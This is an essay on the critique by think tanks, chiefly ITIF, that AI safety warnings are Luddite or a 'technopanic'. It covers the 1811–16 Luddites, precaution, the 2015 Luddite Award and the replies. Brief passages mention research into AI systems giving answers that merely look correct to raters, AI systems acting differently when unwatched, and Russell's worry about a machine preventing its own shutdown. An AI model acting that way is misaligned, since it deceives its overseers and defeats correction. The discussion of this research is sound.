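# Is AI safety research Luddite? The think-tank critique and the replies

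## Luddites, technopanics and precaution: the background

AI safety research is technical and policy work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing severe harm from them. Since 2015 several American policy think tanks, beginning with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), have described warnings about advanced AI as Luddite, technophobic or a "technopanic", meaning a scare out of proportion to the danger. They have applied these labels to Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk as well as to researchers in the field. If the labels are accurate, legislators should discount the warnings and leave developers free to build, because rules written out of fear would deprive the public of the technology's benefits without making anyone safer. Otherwise, discounting the warnings would mean ignoring early notice of harms that may be hard to undo. Safety researchers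 also say that studying how a machine can fail is an ordinary part of building one.

### The machine-breakers of 1811–16

Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, describes the original Luddites as mainly skilled textile workers from the Midlands and the North of England who wrecked machines and terrorised their owners to protect their wages, their jobs and the reputation of their trades.

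The Luddites' campaign began more like a strike than a riot. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, in February and early March 1811 framework knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, went into workshops and removed the jack-wires from the stocking frames, which could not run without them. They left the wires in local churches, to be returned when the employers paid fair prices and hired properly apprenticed men. The employers did not give way. On 11 March, after magistrates had dispersed a crowd of knitters in Nottingham, some of the crowd went on to Arnold and smashed about 60 frames.

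The stocking frame was by then more than two hundred years old. The knitters objected to a wide version of it, on which employers produced cheap material to be cut up and sewn into stockings, and to the hiring of "colts" who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. At Bulwell that November, a band broke into a hosier's house, lost a man to gunfire, and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, but left the standard frames alone. Later bands also broke some standard frames where the owner paid reduced rates or employed women.

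Croppers led the machine-breaking in Yorkshire. They trimmed the nap from woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and they attacked the shearing frames that did the same job but needed less skill. Some of them also murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam-powered looms, often during food riots. War had closed foreign markets to British cloth, and bad harvests had pushed up the price of bread. Binfield thinks the war and the harvests harmed the workers more than any machine did, and that workers attacked the machines because they could reach them.

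The damage was small compared with the state's response. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, estimates that the first wave of attacks in the Midlands destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, a loss of at most £10,000. The government deployed 12,000 troops, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813.

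Historians have largely rejected the popular picture of the Luddites as enemies of machinery. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) distinguished two kinds of wrecking. In the first, workers broke machines, old or new, and burned raw material and haystacks, because people scattered over many villages with no strike fund had few other ways to stop production. He called this "collective bargaining by riot" and included the East Midlands Luddites in it. In the second, workers did object to labour-saving machines, but selectively. The Lancashire wreckers of 1778–80, for example, spared spinning jennies of up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

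Binfield goes further, saying in Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that the Luddites "were totally fine with machines", provided that apprenticed and decently paid workers ran them and the goods were well made. That seems right for Nottinghamshire but too generous for the North, where the croppers objected to the shearing frame itself because it threatened to replace them. Griffin also finds broader grievances against machinery in Lancashire than in either of the other regions. Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels against the Future* (1995) is at the other extreme, treating Luddism as a general resistance to technology, and Binfield recommends it only with caution.

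Some historians also disagree about whether wrecking machines ever worked. Horn reports that the economic historian Joel Mokyr sees the Luddite outbreaks as last-ditch efforts with little chance of success. But Griffin notes that after similar attacks in Wiltshire in 1802, all but the keenest clothiers there did without the new finishing machines for several years.

A critic of AI safety can accept nearly all of this history. Workers with good reasons can still delay a technology that makes later generations richer, and the think tanks are complaining about delay. The history is evidence against the idea that the Luddites acted out of blind fear, because they knew the machines well and had a fair idea of who would be harmed by them.

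### From a name to an insult

The popular picture of the Luddites survived the scholarship. In 1956 a Labour spokesman said in the British Parliament that organised workers were not wedded to a "Luddite philosophy", and he could expect everyone to take the phrase as a reproach. Griffin writes that the word is now scornful shorthand for someone who refuses new technology without thinking. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* describes uses of the insult ranging from comic ineptitude with a video call to stubborn opposition to all change. Some people call themselves Luddites with pride, and one electric guitar is named the Super Luddite.

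When ITIF (2015) introduced the nominees for its annual Luddite Award, it traced "neo-Luddism" to Ned Ludd, whom it described as an Englishman who led a movement to destroy mechanised looms. No such leader existed. Protesters in Nottingham borrowed the name from a story about a Leicestershire apprentice who, when told to "square his needles", took a hammer to his stocking frame.

ITIF's definition of neo-Luddites matters more than its slip about Ludd. It says they have exchanged the sledgehammer for bad ideas, and work to convince policymakers and the public that innovation causes social and economic problems, when it is really the cure. Under that definition, making an argument is enough to qualify, even for someone who doesn't break, ban or delay anything. The ten nominees for 2015 were therefore a varied group. They included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on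 autonomous weapons, states that restricted automatic licence plate readers, governments that favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing, and a paper industry opposed to electronic labels. The taxi drivers and paper makers are by far the most like the Luddites of 1811, because they had a trade to defend. Most people who fear that AI will go badly wrong are not protecting a livelihood from it, and several of the best known have made their money in technology.

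### Technopanic and threat inflation

The other label, "technopanic", was more carefully defined. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013), a law review article about the internet, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to the emergence or use of media or technologies, "especially by the young". Thierer adapted the idea from moral panic theory, the sociological study of how a society comes to treat some group or habit as a threat to its values, and applied it to online child safety, privacy and cybersecurity. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to AI and quotes the definition without the phrase "especially by the young".

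Taken literally, the definition does not require the alarm to be mistaken. An intense response to asbestos, for example, would have been a good thing. The charge of error comes from a second concept, threat inflation, which Thierer takes from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall. It means an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Anyone who calls a warning a technopanic therefore needs to estimate the real danger to show that the warning exaggerates it. Crime statistics can help with that estimate for online predators, but the two sides dispute what a disinterested analysis would conclude about a machine that nobody has yet built.

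Thierer also gives a method for analysing such warnings. He says a fear appeal names a frightening outcome, claims that it will follow unless we act, and concludes that we must restrict the technology. He applies this to violent video games and raises four objections. The evidence that games cause violence may be weak; other influences, such as a child's upbringing, may explain the behaviour; children do not all react alike; and even if some games harm some children, a ban does not follow, because parents can screen the games or teach children about them. The last objection is the most useful for AI, because it can show that a law is unjustified even when the warning behind it is true.

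Thierer favours precedents like Google's Gmail. When it appeared in 2004, some privacy advocates wanted to ban it because software scanned the text of messages to choose advertisements. Users came to understand that no human was reading their mail, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people had accounts. Thierer argues that scares of this kind make the public suspicious, reduce its trust in the people who raise alarms, distract from worse dangers and lead to controls on information. The loss of trust should particularly worry safety researchers, because if they raise false alarms about present systems, people may not listen when they warn about a later one.

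*Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (Maynard, 2015) points to precedents on the other side. It cites *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency report that lists products, including asbestos and PCBs, that did lasting damage after people overlooked or ignored early signs of harm. Neither list shows which kind of case AI is.

### Precaution and permission

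Thierer fears the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. The principle has weak and strong versions, and in much of the argument about AI, one side defends the weak version while the other attacks the strong one.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, lack of proof is only ruled out as a reason for inaction. The best-known statement of this version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. Under the declaration, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The weak version does not specify what those measures should be, so more research or a reporting duty might satisfy it.

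The strong version puts the burden of proof on developers. In the only version Thierer considers in his article, policy should keep people from using an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm. Almost no technology could pass that test, not even a hammer. H. Sterling Burnett, a critic of the principle at the National Center for Policy Analysis, describes an intermediate version, in which the mere possibility of harm calls for precautionary action even without evidence. He objects that the principle is vague and leads to arbitrary regulation. It is vague, which is a reason to ask which version each proposal relies on.

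Respectable scientific bodies sometimes come near the strong version. Maynard recalls the international summit on human gene editing that the American and Chinese academies of sciences and the Royal Society convened in December 2015. Its organisers called any clinical use of edits that pass to later generations irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They asked for a weighing of risks and benefits, which Thierer's formula leaves out, but their default was to wait.

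Permissionless innovation is the opposite default: people may try new technologies without prior approval, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict them. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues for this default, and ITIF's later "innovation principle" is similar. Permissionless innovation contradicts the strong version of precaution but is compatible with the weak one, since a government may let people build without a licence and still pay for research into what could go wrong.

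Thierer allows for exceptions to the default. His 2013 article sets out four responses to a risky technology: prohibition; anticipatory regulation, which curbs uses without a ban; resilience, which prepares people through education, transparency and tools; and adaptation, which leaves them to learn by trial and error. He gives hammers as an example of adaptation and uranium as an example of prohibition, which he accepts may be right because the possible loss of life is catastrophic. He regards such cases as extreme and prefers resilience for information technology.

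Much of the later quarrel is about where advanced AI belongs on this scale. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can correct them, as they did with Gmail. Those who fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, think AI could produce an error that people would not survive or could not correct. Their opponents answer that anyone can imagine a catastrophe for any technology, so a rule that required only an imagined catastrophe would block every technology.

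### Research, warnings and legal limits

Most of AI safety researchers' daily work is less dramatic than this. Developers commonly train an AI system by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and researchers study whether the system learns to give correct answers or answers that look correct to a rater. To test this, a researcher can set problems whose solutions she knows but which the raters would struggle to check, and count how often they approve a wrong answer. Researchers also study whether a system behaves the same way when it has signs that nobody is watching. They give it the same task many times, with and without clues that the task is a test, and compare the results. Neither experiment requires anyone to stop building AI, and both need a working system to study.

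A public warning is a claim, addressed to everyone, that AI may do great harm. Maynard's reply to ITIF was about warnings, and he argued that voicing a concern is not the same as smashing the technology. A legal limit forbids or requires something, and a state enforces it. Only legal limits can stop a company from releasing a product it wants to release, although warnings may help bring such limits about.

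Some AI safety researchers sign open letters, some help to draft bills, and policy work is part of the field, so a critic has some basis for suspecting that research leads to warnings and warnings lead to laws. But research, warnings and laws each need a separate refutation. Showing that a warning is exaggerated requires an argument about probabilities. A law may fail because it costs too much or misses its target, even if the danger is real. Research into a danger may be worth funding precisely because nobody knows yet whether the danger is real. The ten nominees for ITIF's 2015 Luddite Award include public warnings, campaigns and many laws and official decisions, but no item on the list names a research programme.

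Legal limits are not inherently Luddite. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a February 2016 reply to ITIF, asks whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, were Luddites too. Thierer's remark about uranium suggests that he, at least, would not call supporters of the nonproliferation treaty Luddites.

### The think tanks

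ITIF is a Washington think tank for science and technology policy that describes itself as nonpartisan and argues for faster innovation and economic growth. Its Center for Data Innovation does similar work on data and AI. The R Street Institute is a centre-right think tank that promotes free markets and limited, effective government. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is an older and larger conservative institution that supports free enterprise in general. The Abundance Institute, the newest of them, is a non-profit that leans towards free markets and promotes policies and a culture that help emerging technologies flourish.

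All of them depend on outside money. ACM Ubiquity asserts that a handful of technology companies provide most of ITIF's funding, but it names no company and gives no figures, so the claim should count as an opponent's allegation. If it were accurate, it would be a reason to check ITIF's estimates of what regulation costs, but it would hardly refute them.

The circle of critics is fairly small. Thierer's list of his work on AI gives his position as senior fellow at R Street and says he previously worked at the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. In April 2023 he co-wrote an article for AEI against a pause in AI development. That June, R Street and the Center for Data Innovation held a joint event on whether the United States needs a new AI regulator. In May 2024 the Abundance Institute published the technopanic paper he co-wrote. When several of these organizations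 agree about a warning or a bill, they are partly repeating one author's view.

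## The 2015 Luddite Award and the reply by Russell and Tegmark

### The panel of June 2015

The quarrel over the Luddite Award began at an ITIF panel discussion in Washington on 30 June 2015. Elon Musk had told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and Stephen Hawking had warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both had in mind something like superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF asked whether such fears had a basis or were "hyperbolic nonsense" that held back technological progress.

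ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, joined the panel. He founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for the next 20 years, according to ITIF's profile *Robert D. Atkinson*. His guests were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm; and two roboticists, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, lists Russell as a board member of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and both Russell and Veloso as recipients of its grants. Veloso was still one of the least worried people on the panel, so FLI's funding does not seem to have led her to share its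 concerns.

Russell worried that a machine that takes in more information than people and looks further ahead, but has slightly different goals, would cause problems and might find ways to stop people from switching it off. In CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015), he compares his field to a driver who heads for a cliff and hopes to run out of petrol first. According to a second CIO report, he still wanted the research to continue, provided that people could change direction or stop if it was leading somewhere bad. Soares also denied that he was asking anyone to stop working on AI. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, he objected that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to human goals.

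Atkinson agreed with more of this than the later award suggests. He wanted to double or even triple AI research because he expected it to relieve poverty and cure diseases, and InsideSources reported that he also supported money for safety measures. According to ITIF's own account of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, he agreed that work should be happening now to build safety precautions into future systems. He also accepted that society should forgo a benefit if the risk was too high. But he objected to the way the others talked, and warned that doomsday scenarios could dry up research funds or provoke a backlash that would halt progress. He scolded his guests for suggesting to policymakers and the media "that we could all die", and accused some of them of Luddism. Soares answered that it would be an enormous matter if researchers thought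 there was even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race.

Veloso doubted that anyone would soon combine skills such as language and planning in one machine. She compared AI with texting, which causes car accidents but which nobody proposes to remove from phones. She asked for more research money to build protections into future AI. Arkin called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help. He suggested that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of what they planned to build. The panellists estimated that superhuman machines might arrive in anywhere from 5 to 150 years.

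Nobody on the stage wanted to stop AI research, and nobody opposed research into its safety. They disagreed about what to say in public.

### The two AI nominations

ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its Luddite Award on 21 December and opened an online poll to choose the winner. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) lists the previous winners as Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had stopped Tesla from opening stores to sell cars directly to the public. ITIF had therefore sided with Musk, who runs Tesla, the year before it counted him among the Luddites. On the day of the announcement, SpaceX, another of his companies, launched a rocket and landed it safely.

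Two of the ten nominations concerned AI. One went to "alarmists", including Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, for their public warnings of an AI apocalypse. The other went to the campaigners for a legal ban on "killer robots".

In July, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and another AI professor, Toby Walsh, had presented an open letter that FLI had helped to organise. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. The copy that Stop Killer Robots (2015) published gives a later total of 2,981, with 17,190 other endorsers. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. They argued that such weapons need no rare or costly materials, so once one major power builds them the others will follow, and terrorists and warlords will soon buy them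 on the black market.

Gizmodo Australia quotes Atkinson arguing against the ban on the grounds that robots that replace soldiers would make an army stronger and keep its own people out of danger. He also argues that engineers might program the robots to attack only known enemy combatants, which could spare civilians. The signatories had already considered that fewer soldiers would die, but they thought a government that risks fewer of its own people may go to war more readily.

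Press reports conflated the two nominations. Bolton (2016) wrote in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that the weapons letter warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators. The letter is about armed machines that engineers could build within years, such as a quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, and contains no warning about superintelligence. Someone could support a treaty against such weapons while thinking superintelligence is a fantasy.

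### Atkinson's argument

Atkinson's case against the alarmists, in the words that journalists quoted from ITIF's report and in his later statements, comes down to four claims:

1. Fully autonomous machines are "more like a century than a decade" away, so it is premature to worry about them.
2. Talk of an AI apocalypse frightens the public and legislators.
3. Frightened legislators stop paying for AI research, or pay only for research on how to control AI and not for research that enables it.
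4. Society then loses the productivity, jobs and higher wages that AI would have brought.

The argument depends on the forecast more than it seems to. If the danger is a century off, people lose little by keeping quiet about it for a few decades. If it might be ten years off, silence could do great harm, and the rest of the argument would show only that warnings do some harm too. Yet Atkinson gave hardly any support for the date. In the fullest quotation, in Price's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, he mentions IBM's Watson and a thermostat that learns its owner's habits, and points out that devices like these are not going to take over the world. That is true, but Russell and Soares had been talking about machines that did not exist yet. Atkinson also wrote that the long wait "should not be debatable", six months after ITIF had reported that its own panellists disagreed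 by 145 years.

His account of legislators is more plausible. He asked which of them would want to be remembered as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race", and politicians do avoid such a reputation. Fear has held back other technologies. Genetically modified food was also on ITIF's list that year, and public opposition has kept most such crops out of European fields. Even ACM Ubiquity, which attacked the award, counts the supposed hazards of these foods among the alarms that are unsubstantiated, contradicted by the evidence or bogus. If fear held back AI in the same way, the loss would be large, and people who might have benefited from a cure that was never developed would not know whom to blame.

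Atkinson's remark about money for control suggests that he ranked safety research well below research that makes AI more capable, but he had supported it in June and did not argue against it or ask anyone to stop it. He told the news site CNET that calling for safe and responsible development was "not inappropriate" and that the problem was a tone that scares people (quoted in ITIF, 2016).

### The reply of 24 December

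Three days after the nominations, Russell published a reply with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of FLI. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) first pointed out who the supposed Luddites were. Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed two open letters, one in favour of beneficial AI and one against autonomous weapons, and Gates and Musk were famous for driving innovation. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, had also foreseen trouble from superhuman machines. Russell and Tegmark argued that ITIF's standard made them Luddites too, which left the word meaningless.

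This is a good argument against the label, but it does little to show that AI is dangerous. Price reports that ITIF defined a Luddite as someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies, which hardly describes people who spend their working lives introducing them. But success with software or rockets does not make a person good at forecasting AI, and Turing and Wiener died decades before anyone built the systems in dispute. The researchers' signatures are better evidence, although they show only that thousands of people in the field did not regard safety work as a threat to it.

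ITIF's critics also tended to judge the speaker. ACM Ubiquity complained that the award curtailed debate by name-calling, then remarked that Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science and technology, as far as its writer knew. Its better argument was a comparison with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule wasteful spending and often aimed at publicly funded research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, thought those awards made people afraid to take the risks that discovery depends on. ITIF also used an award to ridicule its targets, but did so in the name of risk-taking.

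#### Decades of lead time

Russell and Tegmark's strongest argument holds even if Atkinson's forecast is right. They wrote that the hardest questions about keeping AI beneficial may take decades to answer, so researchers should start early enough to have the answers when people need them. Researchers could wait 20 years if they knew that superintelligence was 60 years away and that the safety problem would take 40 years to solve, but in 2015 nobody knew either number. The panel's estimates for superintelligence ranged from 5 to 150 years, and there was no estimate for solving the safety problem, so delaying the research meant gambling that there would be enough time to finish it.

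Starting early was also cheap. Russell and Tegmark mention $10 million for safety research from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts corporate investment in AI in 2015 at $25.43 billion, about a thousand times the two sums combined.

Early research may be wasted, since nobody can run tests on a machine whose design is unknown, but some problems depend less on the design. Russell had pointed out at the panel that people disagree about values, which makes it hard to specify the right goals for any machine.

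This part of the reply is odd because Atkinson had conceded the point in June. Russell and Tegmark attributed to ITIF the view that studying long-term safety is unnecessary and may reduce funding. In the passages that journalists quoted, he blames doomsday scenarios and a "negative campaign" for the threat to funding, not the studies themselves. But he had invited the misreading by calling it premature to worry, since a legislator who read that would probably not conclude that safety research was urgent.

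Russell and Tegmark also accused him of misrepresenting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry. ITIF had summarised Bostrom as saying that superintelligent machines would seek to enslave or exterminate us, and had mentioned Skynet, the computer that becomes self-aware in the *Terminator* films. Russell and Tegmark called self-awareness a red herring. They were right, because the problem Russell described at the panel requires only a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal.

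#### The comparison with chemical and biological weapons

Russell and Tegmark defended a ban on autonomous weapons by comparing its supporters to the biologists and chemists who had backed the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans did not stop biology and chemistry from flourishing. They also did not harm American security, as President Nixon had emphasised when he proposed the Biological Weapons Convention.

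The comparison refutes ITIF's claim that the battle to ban autonomous weapons works against innovation that improves people's lives, because a state can forbid one use of a science and allow the rest. It is less convincing on security. A country with nuclear weapons loses little by giving up biological weapons, which are slow and hard to aim, whereas Atkinson expected autonomous weapons to be very useful. Russell also told GBH (2015), Boston's public broadcaster, about a weapon that requires human approval in one mode and kills without it when someone flips a switch, and it is hard to see how an inspector could verify the switch's position. Even with biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after it signed the convention.

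The comparison also does not extend to superintelligence. Most chemists have no interest in making poison gas, and the signatories said that most AI researchers likewise have no interest in building AI weapons. But several leading AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, so a ban on it would forbid one of the field's goals.

#### Accidents and public trust

Russell and Tegmark then reversed the funding argument. They wrote that without answers about control, a local failure could reduce public confidence in AI and slow the research. Their example was the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. The signatories of the weapons letter had similarly feared that AI weapons would cause "a major public backlash" and deprive society of the technology's benefits, and Russell made the same point to GBH.

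Both sides therefore believed that a frightened public might turn against AI. Atkinson expected the fear to come from talk of AI's dangers, while Russell and Tegmark expected it to come from accidents and weapons. People are probably more afraid of a disaster they have seen than of one they have read about, so Russell and Tegmark's argument was stronger in that respect. But the Flash Crash was a poor example, because it did not visibly slow AI research. Stanford HAI finds that corporate investment in AI grew about fortyfold between 2013 and 2025.

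#### The complaint about tone

Atkinson's main complaint was about tone, which the reply barely addresses. Russell and Tegmark wrote that he seemed to want AI researchers to hide potential risks to humanity rather than risk any loss of funding. That would settle the matter if he had asked for silence, since a researcher who conceals a danger to protect a budget is behaving badly. But researchers can change their tone and still describe a risk plainly, giving reasons and a probability without talking about demons.

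Soares had come closer to an answer with his estimate of five percent. If that figure is about right, alarming language is fair and a soothing tone would mislead people. Anyone who calls the language inflated has to argue for a much lower figure. Atkinson offered only his figure of a century, and Russell and Tegmark offered no probability, so the charge of threat inflation still lacked the estimate it needs. Soares did admit that press coverage was often sensational, and complained that he could hardly appear in an article without two pictures of the Terminator, so some of the alarm Atkinson heard came from the pictures that editors chose.

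### The result of January 2016

On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote in a field of ten. The vote was an online poll with no controlled sample, so it is not evidence of what the public thought, let alone of whether the alarm was justified.

In his statement, Atkinson asked whether ITIF thought Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology but said they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by demonising AI. He added that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe, but that remarks about summoning the demon took the field two steps back.

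ITIF had thus given its Luddite Award to people it did not consider Luddites. This concession gave Russell and Tegmark their first point, but it also made ITIF's position easier to defend. Atkinson no longer had to show that the winners opposed technology, only that their words would do damage. ITIF said the damage would come from panic, which could discourage "more robust public and private investment" in AI.

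### AI investment since 2015

The warnings became more frequent after 2016 and reached far more people, so the years since are a reasonable test of what Atkinson predicted.

Russell and Tegmark had already pointed to record investment during the two years in which the debate intensified, and to the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI, the research organisation that Musk and others had just founded. Gizmodo Australia made much the same argument. This evidence was thin at the time, because it covered only two years and the OpenAI money had not yet been spent. Later figures are much stronger evidence. Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $25.43 billion in 2015, $33.82 billion in 2016, $103.27 billion in 2019 and $581.69 billion in 2025, which is nearly 23 times the 2015 figure.

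These totals include mergers, minority stakes and share offerings as well as private investment, so much of the money was spent on buying companies or shares in them rather than on research. But private investment alone was $344.66 billion in 2025, more than 13 times the total for all categories in 2015.

The only serious fall in investment was from $360.73 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. Most of the drop came in 2022, before the most famous open letters about AI appeared in 2023, so the timing does not fit if a defender of Atkinson might want to blame the letters. More than half of the decline was in mergers and acquisitions. Investment began to rise again in 2024, while the warnings were still circulating, and more than doubled in 2025.

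Atkinson's worry was partly about public money, where the evidence is patchier than it is for corporate investment. Stanford HAI estimates that the United States government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, a small sum beside the $285.9 billion of American private investment in AI in 2025 alone. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* finds that the potential value of AI contracts at the Department of Defense has risen 1,605 percent since 2024, to $90.7 billion, though the department may never pay that in full. Brookings found that federal AI contracts were shifting from short experimental ones to multiyear ones. Neither pattern suggests that the government has been frightened away from AI.

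Some academic research did come under threat in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that leading AI scientists feared proposed budget cuts and layoffs at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. But these were general cuts. The Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* notes that the White House and the House of Representatives proposed to slash other science while increasing funding for AI-related research. Politicians who feared being remembered as godfathers of the apocalypse would have cut the AI funding instead.

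Atkinson had allowed that funding might continue but go only towards control. None of these figures separates safety research from the rest, so they cannot show how much it received, but they do indicate that "enabling" research was not short of money. Stanford HAI reports in its chapter on research that industry now produces over 90 percent of notable AI models and that the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

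ITIF's prediction that funding could dry up was wrong, probably because companies invest in AI to make money, a motive Atkinson's argument left out. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but that is a much weaker claim than ITIF's. In one important case, alarm even brought money in. Maynard noted in his reply to ITIF, which TechCentral republished, that Musk had responded to his own fears by helping to launch OpenAI, in effect accelerating AI.

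In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ITIF (2026) called such a ban "a profound mistake" that would hand China a strategic advantage. In the same statement, its new president, Daniel Castro, supported safety research, testing and security work alongside the development of more capable AI, and asked Congress to keep strengthening that work. ITIF now wants Congress to provide more funding for AI control, which Atkinson in 2015 had treated as what would be left after the useful funding had gone.

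### Capabilities and the forecast of a century

Atkinson's forecast has been more accurate than his prediction about money. As he predicted, no superintelligence appeared in the decade after the award, which ended in December 2025. The panellist who gave the low estimate of five years was wrong. Atkinson's forecast for the century cannot be checked for a long time, and "full autonomy" is vague, so people may argue about when it has arrived.

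AI has nevertheless advanced in a way that the calmer members of the 2015 panel did not foresee. Veloso predicted that if robots played soccer very well by 2050, they would know only how to play soccer, not how to speak languages or scramble eggs. She also named natural language and planning as abilities she did not expect anyone to integrate. Her prediction about robots may still prove right, but software combined many separate skills within a few years. A single language model can now converse in dozens of languages, write and correct computer programs, interpret photographs and plan tasks with many steps.

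AI has raised productivity outside the laboratory too. Studies collected by Stanford HAI found gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. Stanford HAI estimates that about 53 percent of people were using generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, which means it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Atkinson promised these benefits in 2015, and they arrived during a decade of prominent warnings about AI.

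It is still unclear whether superintelligence is near. Rapid growth in computing power and in the range of tasks that AI can do makes an early arrival more plausible than it was in 2015, but nobody knows what is still missing or how long it will take to develop. Informed people still disagree. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, to delay superintelligence until 2040, which makes sense only if the group expects it sooner without a delay. (In 2015 Russell and Tegmark had said that their movement did not aim to slow AI research.) ITIF still regards many of the direst risks as speculative. ITIF (2026) summarises Atkinson's view of AI's near future as a few hiccups followed by robust growth, like the path of the internet after the dot-com crash.

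The wide range of opinion about the date weakens Atkinson's argument more than it weakens Russell and Tegmark's reply, because their case for starting early holds whether the machine is ten years away or eighty. Atkinson's case against alarm depended on the danger being remote, and he would find it much harder today to say that the date should not be debatable.

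## The 2016 report that called AI a tool like a shovel

ITIF made its case against the alarmists at greater length in June 2016, five months after it announced the winner of the award. Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed five myths: that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy their privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. He thought the public was close to believing these myths, and that policymakers might then slow AI down, which would hurt incomes, health care and the environment.

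Atkinson begins his answer to the extinction myth by joking that we will be lucky if machines ever become smart enough to make us a sandwich. He then calls it "a sad commentary" that the public has become "so technophobic" as to take such science fiction seriously. ITIF had called a few famous people Luddites in 2015, and Atkinson was now applying a similar label to the whole public. The label fits badly, because the same public later adopted generative AI faster than it had adopted the personal computer, and people can use a technology every day while worrying about where it is going.

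In July, during the week of a White House discussion on AI, he published a shorter version in HuffPost, titled *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*. He quoted Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland without children" and said the children would be missing because AI had killed everyone. In *Superintelligence*, the phrase describes a rich society of machines with no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Russell and Tegmark had already accused ITIF of misrepresenting Bostrom, and this is a clearer example than theirs.

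Atkinson was attacking public warnings about AI and the laws that frightened policymakers might pass in response, not safety research. In the same report, he asks policymakers to "significantly increase support" for AI research, including work on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". He also includes the qualification in Musk's remark about the demon, that AI is a threat especially if nobody designs systems that can remain under human control. Musk was therefore worried about a lack of the research that Atkinson recommends three pages later.

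### Four reasons to dismiss extinction

Atkinson first argued that AI was not advancing fast enough to be dangerous. Silicon chips were no longer gaining processing power at the old rate, and progress was "relatively modest" outside deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. Both observations were fair in 2016. But his exception for deep learning proved important, because today's language models are products of it. Developers also got round the slowdown in chips by using far more of them.

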